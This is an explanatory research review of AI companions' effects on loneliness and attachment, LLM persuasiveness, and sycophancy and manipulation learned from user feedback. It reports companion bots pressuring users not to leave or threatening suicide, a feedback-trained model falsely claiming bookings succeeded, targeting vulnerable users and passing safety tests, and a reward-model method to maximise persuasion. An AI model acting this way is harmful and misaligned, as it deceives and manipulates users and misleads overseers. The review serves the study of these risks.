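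Kirk and colleagues had more success when they varied warmth. They found a pattern in the internal numbers of the model Llama 3.1 70B that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user. By strengthening or weakening this pattern, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to use one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

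At first, people found the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference was four points. But people with warmer models also felt about six points sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues compare the pattern to habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Moderately warm models produced the most attachment, while very warm ones put some people off.

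The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. It also rose among people with the colder models, though more slowly, so part of it may have been regret at losing a daily routine. Participants felt less understood as the weeks went by, whereas those in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues felt more understood. The two trials used different chatbots and somewhat different questions, and neither trial explains the contradiction.

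### Relief from loneliness

Talking to an AI companion can make people feel less lonely for a while. In one experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and three colleagues, people rated their loneliness and then spent 15 minutes with one of three GPT-4 chatbots. One was a companion called Jessie, one was a general assistant that gave no emotional responses, and one could help only with unit conversion, basic arithmetic and grammar. According to De Freitas, the companion relieved loneliness more than a task-based assistant, watching a YouTube video or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard explained most of the benefit. People who used a companion every day for a week felt better after each session, but the improvement didn't build up over the week.

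Over time, a person may still do more good than a chatbot. De Freitas describes an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly face to face, which may have helped. In a separate six-week study, students who used an AI companion designed for well-being became less lonely than students without it and felt more connected to their university.

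Many users speak warmly of their AI companions. In one study cited by De Freitas, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from committing suicide. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study, who is autistic and feels his family doesn't understand him, said his companion helps his mental health and is worth the $40 he pays. Another participant felt lonely on a trip and sent her companion a photograph of the place. It recommended a nearby restaurant and claimed to have eaten there with colleagues. She knew it had made the story up, but said that for a moment she no longer felt alone.

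Sahandi and Banks found that users could feel a deep sense of companionship with an AI without believing that it had a mind. Users with closer bonds felt much more cared for, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness in general. Users know best how a conversation felt, but they can't know how lonely they would have been without it. Estimating that requires comparing them with other people.

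### Does it replace human contact?

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), the trial with the clearest comparison, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. Overall, the groups didn't differ reliably in loneliness, social health or relationships after 21 days. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Kirk and colleagues, who had many more participants, detected no benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks of conversations.

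Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. People who wanted company more at the start were also more likely to see it as humanlike. The measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so it doesn't show that those relationships got worse. The link is also a correlation between two of the participants' own judgments, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot but not how humanlike it seemed.

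*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but also socialising slightly less. These results are also easy to misread, because everyone used ChatGPT and the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

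*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people who spent more time with a chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for how participants had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a maximum of nearly 28. The researchers did randomly assign voices and topics, but the evidence that these had an effect is weak. The March 2025 text reports small advantages for voice that disappeared with heavy use, while another version of the abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

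In an observational study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia over about a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys, and that 26% to 30% used chatbots socially at any given time. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and increased use also preceded greater isolation. The study measured isolation with a single question. When it used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but use no longer predicted feeling disconnected. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than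 the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

The other study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed people who already used Character.AI, a service with many fictional and romantic characters. Of 1,182 users, 439 answered a second survey about 12 months after the first. Heavier use at the start didn't directly predict lower well-being a year later. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used companions more at the time of the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

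These associations are small. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent, on average, 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each standard deviation less time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two links one standard deviation more intensive use to about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being through less time with people. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being, so they can't tell which changed first. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, which adds doubt, although most of those who dropped out had left the recruitment platform.

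### Why cause is hard to establish

A survey can record chatbot use followed by deeper loneliness even when the chatbot didn't cause it. Suppose a woman's closest friend starts to drift away in March. She feels lonelier, begins talking to a companion chatbot in the evenings, and by July the friendship is over. The chatbot may have changed nothing, made those months easier, or kept her from phoning anyone else. Folk and Dunn asked about break-ups, house moves and other major events, and found that these didn't predict more chatbot use. But friendships often fade without any event that a questionnaire would pick up.

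A randomised trial avoids this problem, but it mostly gives companions to people who weren't looking for one. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Five or ten minutes of use a day for a month may have little effect on such people, and that result may not apply to someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night. Researchers could study heavy users more directly by recruiting them and paying a random half to stop. Losing a companion can be distressing, so they would have to wait for that distress to pass before measuring other effects.

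Averages may also hide opposite effects. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of 404 regular users, found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness. It identified seven types of user, some of whom seemed to benefit while others seemed at risk. People with few social contacts have the strongest reasons to seek a companion, but Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which those who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being.

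Reliance doesn't always come with visible harm, either. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. It found signs of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance or deferring to the AI's judgement, in 63.2% of the conversations, and signs of harm to the user or their relationships in 10.5%. As with the Claude conversations, the true share of harm may be higher. But someone who relies on a companion every evening isn't necessarily worse off, and a safeguard that treated every such user as harmed would interrupt many conversations that people value.

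### Companions that resist being left

Some AI companions use emotional pressure when people try to end a conversation. De Freitas reports an audit of five major companion apps, all of which did this. One character said "I exist solely for you, remember?", and another described grabbing the user's wrist. In an experiment with members of the general public, such tactics kept people engaged for longer.

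These messages put open pressure on users, and De Freitas thinks they work because they appeal to the urge to look after others. A user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. This would explain why a plea can work even on a person who knows that software has no feelings, much as people can cry at a film they know is fiction. It also suggests that users might give companions care that would otherwise go to a relative or friend, and so have less human contact, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

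Chen and Hiniker's participants encountered both gentle and alarming behaviour from their AI companions. Many companions ended every message with another question. One repeatedly asked its user whether she really loved it, and responded to her answers with disbelief. When another woman visited her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with a person instead of with it. When a third woman tried to break up with a character that had become possessive and insulting, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't real, but it frightened her enough that she is afraid to try such a relationship again.

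A sample of sixteen people, recruited partly because they had posted about their experiences online, can't establish how common this behaviour is. It is also unclear how much of it the companies intended. A user had created the character who threatened suicide and based him on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the model may have been playing the role faithfully. But companies have a reason to tolerate such behaviour, because companion apps typically make money from users who stay. Companions don't always discourage users from seeing other people, though. When one user said she would like to go out and meet people, her companion agreed that she should, then added that she would always have it in the meantime.

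### When a companion changes or disappears

A company can end or alter thousands of relationships with AI companions with a single update. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users could still talk to their companions, but many felt that they were no longer the same characters. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts that found more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health after the change. OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025 drew a similar but milder reaction. When researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing various things, the users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet.

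*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 closures, restrictions and other changes on 19 services between February 2023 and May 2026. It compared posts on the services' Reddit forums before and after each event, using other forums to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several of these reactions were stronger when the change removed features people used to maintain the relationship, or when the company did little to help them cope.

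People who post about a companion on Reddit are probably more attached than most users, and the wording of a post isn't enough to diagnose someone. The average reaction also looks worse because Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access completely or there was already evidence that they had reacted badly to it. Their results describe what happens when a disruption upsets people, not what happens after a typical update.

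Even a change meant to protect users can distress them, as it did some under-18s when Character.AI stopped them from having open-ended chats. When the companion app Soulmate closed, many of the 58 users in one study described the loss as a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. The way a company makes such a change also matters. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI interaction was about to end than when it stopped suddenly, and the warning helped the most attached people more than others.

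## Do more capable models influence people more?

Companies replace the models behind their chatbots every few months, usually with more capable ones. If influence grows with capability, each new model sways users a little more than the last, even if nobody intended it. Whether capability has this effect is hard to test because a new model usually differs from the old one in several ways at once, including its size, its post-training and the range of things people use it for.

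In 2023, Burtell and Woodside predicted that AI could become a stronger persuader than a dedicated human. An AI system can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one. It doesn't get tired or lose patience, and it costs little to run. It can also gain more trust than it deserves by playing a role, such as that of a mental health professional. Most of these advantages come from being software, so less capable chatbots have them too.

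AI doesn't tire, but in experiments this has mattered less than one might expect. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with champion debaters and canvassers, the humans didn't become less persuasive over a run of conversations. However, they worked in sessions of up to four hours, and Burtell and Woodside also had in mind a system that spends months encouraging a patient to exercise. Burtell and Woodside were right that AI would make arguments cheaper to write, but reaching people is still expensive, so the estimated saving per persuaded voter is modest. The AI accounts in the Zurich experiment on Reddit played roles and were persuasive, but it is unclear how much the roles helped.

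Burtell and Woodside also expected AI to be at a disadvantage in persuading people because it has no body and people distrust machines. So far there is little sign of either disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their effect, and other research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

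### Does size make a model more persuasive?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers tested 19 models on 707 political positions with 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured their effect against a control group.

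Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points further. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, conversation added 3.6 points. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but their study was much smaller.

The researchers measured a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in its pre-training. The largest model used more than ten thousand times as much as the smallest. Across all models, ten times more compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasion (uncertainty range 1.07 to 2.13). Some of the models were open, meaning anyone can download and retrain them, so the researchers could give these the same post-training on ordinary conversations. Among them, the gain for ten times more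 compute was 1.83 points, which is good evidence that size itself matters.

Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimated gain from greater size was only 0.32 points, with a plausible range of −1.2 to 1.9. That range is too wide to rule out an effect of size, but differences in post-training were large enough to hide any such effect.

| Model | Estimated training compute, compared with GPT-4o | Shift in opinion |
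|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Same | 8.6 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | Same | 11.8 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | About 5.5 times | 10.5 pp |
| Grok-3 | About 12 times | 9.1 pp |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. In a direct comparison, the gap between them was 3.5 points.

Suppose a company has a model that shifts opinions by 10.6 points, the baseline Hackenburg and colleagues give for leading models, and trains a successor with a hundred times as much compute. The predicted gain is 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, or about 3.2 points in total, so the successor would shift opinions by about 13.8 points. If the company instead kept the model the same size and changed only the post-training, a 3.5-point gain like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o would bring it to 14.1. Matching that gain through compute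 alone would take about 160 times as much compute (3.5 ÷ 1.59 = 2.2 tenfold increases).

The figure of 160 is very rough, and could be as low as 44 or as high as 1,900 given the plausible range for the effect of compute. It is also biased towards post-training, because it compares one unusually large difference between two versions of GPT-4o with an average gain from compute. A company that buys more compute can expect a small gain in persuasiveness. New post-training could have a larger effect, but it might make the model less persuasive.

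### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, using two methods. The first was to further train a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This made no reliable difference to how persuasive the model was.

The second method put into practice Burtell and Woodside's idea of a team of speechwriters. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o, called the *reward model*, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafts at least 12 replies, the reward model scores them, and the software sends the one with the highest score. If someone objects that a new bus lane would slow their drive to work, the reward model might predict that their agreement will end up at 52 after an appeal to fairness and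 at 57 after some figures on journey times.

Using a fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the open models' replies added 2.3 points to an effect of about 7.3. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That may well be true, but the experiment doesn't show that a system made only of small models would do as well, because the small model had GPT-4o's help.

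Reward models made the companies' own models just 0.6 points more persuasive on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so using a reward model to pick the best one makes less difference.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Versions of the same small Llama model wrote most of the texts. Training the model on persuasive arguments increased its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations, but then training it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added nothing. However, they had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, so part of the gain may have come from undoing damage caused by that training. The preference training also reused data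 from the training on persuasive arguments, and it changed the model's weights instead of choosing among finished replies. The study is a reason to doubt that imitation never works, but it provides little evidence about reward models.

### More facts, less accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. The instruction to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction.

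The researchers call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its *information density*. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between their experimental conditions. The same pattern later appeared in the contest with debaters. But information density can't explain all the gains in persuasion. Choosing replies with a reward model made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 points.

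The extra claims were often less accurate. An automated checker rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August version, which persuaded people less. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were more accurate. Among companies' own models, newer and larger ones weren't always more accurate. For example, GPT-3.5 made fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-4.5, released more than two years later.

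Across all the conditions, false claims did not add to persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. The researchers also told a large Llama model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. That is a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a model told to give as much evidence as possible eventually runs out of reliable facts and uses weaker material.

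Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of a system built to be as persuasive as possible, one that combined the most persuasive model, instruction and training they had tested. They estimated that it would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. This estimate covers only one model, so nobody knows whether the effects of more persuasive models last longer.

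### What newer models add

Those experiments ended in May 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people that August and November. The chatbots argued about raising the American minimum wage or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. On immigration, they raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, so some of the difference may come from the extra time people spent with the chatbot.

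Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least, with GPT and Gemini models in between. General ability doesn't explain this ranking, because when Grok 4 came out, it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent gains in capability have made models substantially more persuasive. The raw results from August and November can't be compared directly, because the chatbots argued for different sides and with different people. But Grok 4 took part in both rounds, so the other models can be measured against it. The table shows how much more persuasive than Grok 4 each company's model was on the minimum wage.

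| Company | Lead over Grok 4 in August | Lead over Grok 4 in November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.2 pp (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.0 pp (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Google | 1.4 pp (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 2.9 pp (Gemini 3) |
| OpenAI | −1.0 pp (GPT-4.1) | 3.8 pp (GPT-5) |

Every company's newer model had a larger lead than its older one, which weakly supports the conclusion. Each lead is uncertain by several points, and all of them depend on the same Grok results, so if Grok 4 happened to do badly in November, all three rivals would appear to have improved. In the contest with debaters, which ran until May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best of the six models Hackenburg and colleagues used. It was also one of the newest, but the newest models from other companies didn't match it.

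Chen and colleagues reused the instruction to provide facts, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. In the conversations they analysed, opinions shifted further when the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. Named sources and statistics made no difference. This doesn't prove that the suggestions persuade people, because a chatbot may suggest actions mainly to those who are already changing their minds. Even so, information density is a less general explanation of persuasion than the 2025 results implied.

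How well a model can persuade is also separate from whether it will try. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a follow-up by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models try to argue for clearly harmful positions when asked. In August 2025, even the model that tried least often did so in about a quarter of cases. The follow-up reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, while Google's newer model did worse than its predecessor.

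### Persuading people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found no sign that models that are better at changing opinions are also better at getting people to act. They had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

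The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of conversation. The combinations that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. In the second experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best instructions for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the techniques worked best for getting signatures, at 23.7 points.

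A moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed, because one experiment had only 15 combinations and the other only eight instructions. All eight instructions also worked fairly well, which left little variation to explain. Still, a plausible reason for the mismatch is that opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons doesn't need 20 facts about them, but may need a reminder that signing takes a minute. Ranking models by how much they change opinions could therefore be a poor way to predict which ones will affect what people do.

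### Does it help to know the user?

Personalisation made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. The researchers gave some chatbots the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and also trained models and reward models on data that included age, education and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

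A much larger figure often cited in this debate, including by Dalmiere and colleagues, comes from an experiment with 900 people by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. The odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher with GPT-4 using personal information than with a human who had none, so the figure combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of using an AI. An increase in odds of this size would raise a 50% chance of being persuaded to about 64%. In their own study, Dalmiere and colleagues personalised GPT-4's texts using each reader's background and values, and these texts moved opinions no further than neutral ones. They didn't test GPT-4 without personalisation, so they can't say whether personalisation helped.

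Evidence from 2026 on personalised persuasion is still mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so a company that misjudges its users may do worse by personalising than by using a generic appeal. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that secretly adapt to physiological signals, notes that some experiments found tailoring helped, while large ones found little benefit.

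The effects may be small partly because conversation is already personal. A chatbot that has no information about someone's age or party can still answer the objection they have just typed, so a profile may add little. The experiments also used only a few facts from a questionnaire, so they didn't test what a system could do with a year of someone's conversations in its memory.

### What capability adds besides persuasive force

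A more capable model can influence people in more areas of life, even if it is no more persuasive in any one conversation. People ask a model for help with a medical result or a difficult email to their landlord only if they think it can do the job. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in digital media generally, the number of people who see something varies far more than how persuasive it is. Suppose a new model is 10% more persuasive than the old one, but people consult it on three times as many decisions. Its total influence would be 1.1 × 3 = 3.3 times as large, with nearly all of the increase coming from wider use. An experiment that measures the effect of a single conversation would detect only the 10% increase in persuasiveness.

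More capable models can also infer things that people haven't said. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, describes a person who complained that protests block traffic and bother their friends. The model inferred that practical points would work better than principles, and explained what protests achieve. In another case, a person mentioned being a "lab tech", and the model adapted its argument to a scientific way of thinking. These are selected successes, so they show that models can do this but not how often it works.

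AI systems built to play the board game Diplomacy needed a good model of how people play, as well as skill at the game. Players negotiate in private and have to judge what the others intend. Burtell and Woodside describe how Meta first built a system that learned a version of the game without conversation, purely by playing against itself. It beat human players in a two-player game but did extremely poorly alongside programs trained on human play. Meta's later system, Cicero, predicted other players' intentions and adapted its messages to them. It came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

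Finally, developers can't fully explain or predict how a complex model will affect people. Because nobody writes a model's weights by hand, Burtell and Woodside consider it unclear how to give a model a property such as honesty, and the same seems true of persuasiveness. Outside researchers measured the jump in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o but couldn't tell which change in training had caused it. Chen and colleagues can only speculate about why an instruction that helped Claude held GPT-5 back. A company therefore can't rely on tests of an earlier version. An estimate of GPT-4o's influence in March 2025 based on the August 2024 results would have been more than a quarter too low.

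## Can a system learn to manipulate people without being told?

A company can train a chatbot to manipulate people without meaning to, if it rewards the chatbot for approval and manipulation wins approval. Post-training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, but a score doesn't record why someone liked a reply. A woman who asks for comments on her business plan might approve of the reply because the chatbot found a mistake in her budget, because it called the plan brilliant, or because it made her doubt herself and then reassured her. Training would reinforce any of these behaviours if it raised the score, although only finding the mistake helps her.

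In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. In their analysis, a reply's probability after training is proportional to its earlier probability times e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favours reward. Agreement becomes more common if this multiplier is larger, on average, for replies that agree with the user's false belief than for replies that correct it.

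Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and agreement earns a reward of 1 while correction earns 0. With β = 1, the multiplier for agreement is 2.72, and the rate of agreement rises to (0.30 × 2.72) ÷ (0.30 × 2.72 + 0.70) = 54%. With β = 2, it rises to 76%. But if the model agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 2.7% with β = 1, so a model that is confident of the facts is much less likely to learn to agree with false claims.

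Training of this kind amplifies a bias in the ratings but doesn't create one, so its effect depends heavily on how strongly people prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured that preference in three large sets of human ratings and found it was weak. In a set collected by Anthropic, the reply people chose was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. The margin was slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on pairs of replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to capture diverse values. Much of the preference was for replies that agreed with users who were right. But when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while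 Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

People may dislike being corrected more than they enjoy extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and tested how often it stayed accurate when a user pushed back. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, compared with 59.6% without special instructions. Yet people rated the more accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying. Versions told to flatter scored no higher than the ordinary one, but each of the two studies had about 50 people per version, so they could have missed a small difference.

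### Changing the person who gives the reward

A system can also gain approval by changing what a person approves of. This idea comes from research on recommendation systems, including the Berkeley simulations mentioned earlier. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more material exists for them or because strong tastes produce more clicks than mild ones. In the paper's simulations, a system trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a system that considered only the next click did the same to a lesser degree.

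Carroll, Foote and colleagues turned this into a general theory in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function to score each action *a* in each situation *s*. In their version, the reward R(s, a; θ) also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action affects both the next situation and the next θ. A system that maximises the sum of these rewards can choose actions the person already likes, or it can change θ so that its actions score higher.

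Suppose Maya asks a chatbot for the news on two evenings, and each time it can give her a calm summary or an alarming one. At first she rates calm summaries 6 and alarming ones 4. An alarming summary makes her anxious from then on. Once anxious, she rates alarming summaries 10 and calm ones 2, because she thinks the calm ones hide something.

| Summaries on the two evenings | Ratings as she gives them | Judged by her original preferences | Judged by the preferences she ends up with |
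|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, calm | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Calm, alarming | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Alarming, calm | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Alarming, alarming | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

A chatbot that maximises her ratings as they come in will alarm her on both evenings, although nobody rewarded it for making her anxious. It loses two points on the first evening and gains four on the second. This plan is the worst by her original preferences and the best by her later ones.

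If the chatbot considered only the next rating, it would give Maya a calm summary, which would get a 6 rather than a 4. But looking less far ahead doesn't always help. Clickbait gets a click immediately but reduces trust later, and a short-sighted system ignores that later loss. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying systems that look further ahead.

### Whose preferences should count?

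Carroll and colleagues show that problems can also arise from using a person's original preferences as the standard, which seems the obvious choice in Maya's case. A therapy chatbot that serves a man's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Serving someone's original preferences can even mean changing the person. In another of their examples, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

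If a system is judged by the preferences a person ends up with, almost nothing limits how it can influence them, because it can change their preferences to ones that favour what it did. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback comes close to this, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when any flattery or false air of authority has already affected them.

The numbers alone can't settle the question, because the table would be the same if the calm summaries were pop songs and the alarming ones were opera, and many people would call that change an education. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each either allowed some unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious standards allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. If two calm evenings represent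 Maya's life without the chatbot, this standard would prevent both the shift to alarming news and the shift to opera.

### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn harmful tactics from user feedback alone. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

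| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The rest of the conversation, if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them went ahead |
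| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The advice setting is closest to Maya's case, because the model first changed what users did and then received the better rating. In the other settings, it mostly exploited preferences users already had.

Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of the therapy users vulnerable. Even when this share was 2%, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the rest suitable advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost approval from the other 98%, so the model could earn the most reward by telling users apart. Its background information described the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent, but the model still targeted them when the researchers left out that description.

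Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, their scores did not differ from the original's. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour sometimes backfired. Mixing in ordinary safety examples barely reduced the behaviour in therapy chats, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer people away from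 booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That is harder to catch, because a travel agent might sensibly ask the same thing.

The model was small even for 2024, although the researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had about three times as many weights. The more serious limit is that the researchers simulated the users and built in their weaknesses. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers allowed up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would learn to change someone gradually.

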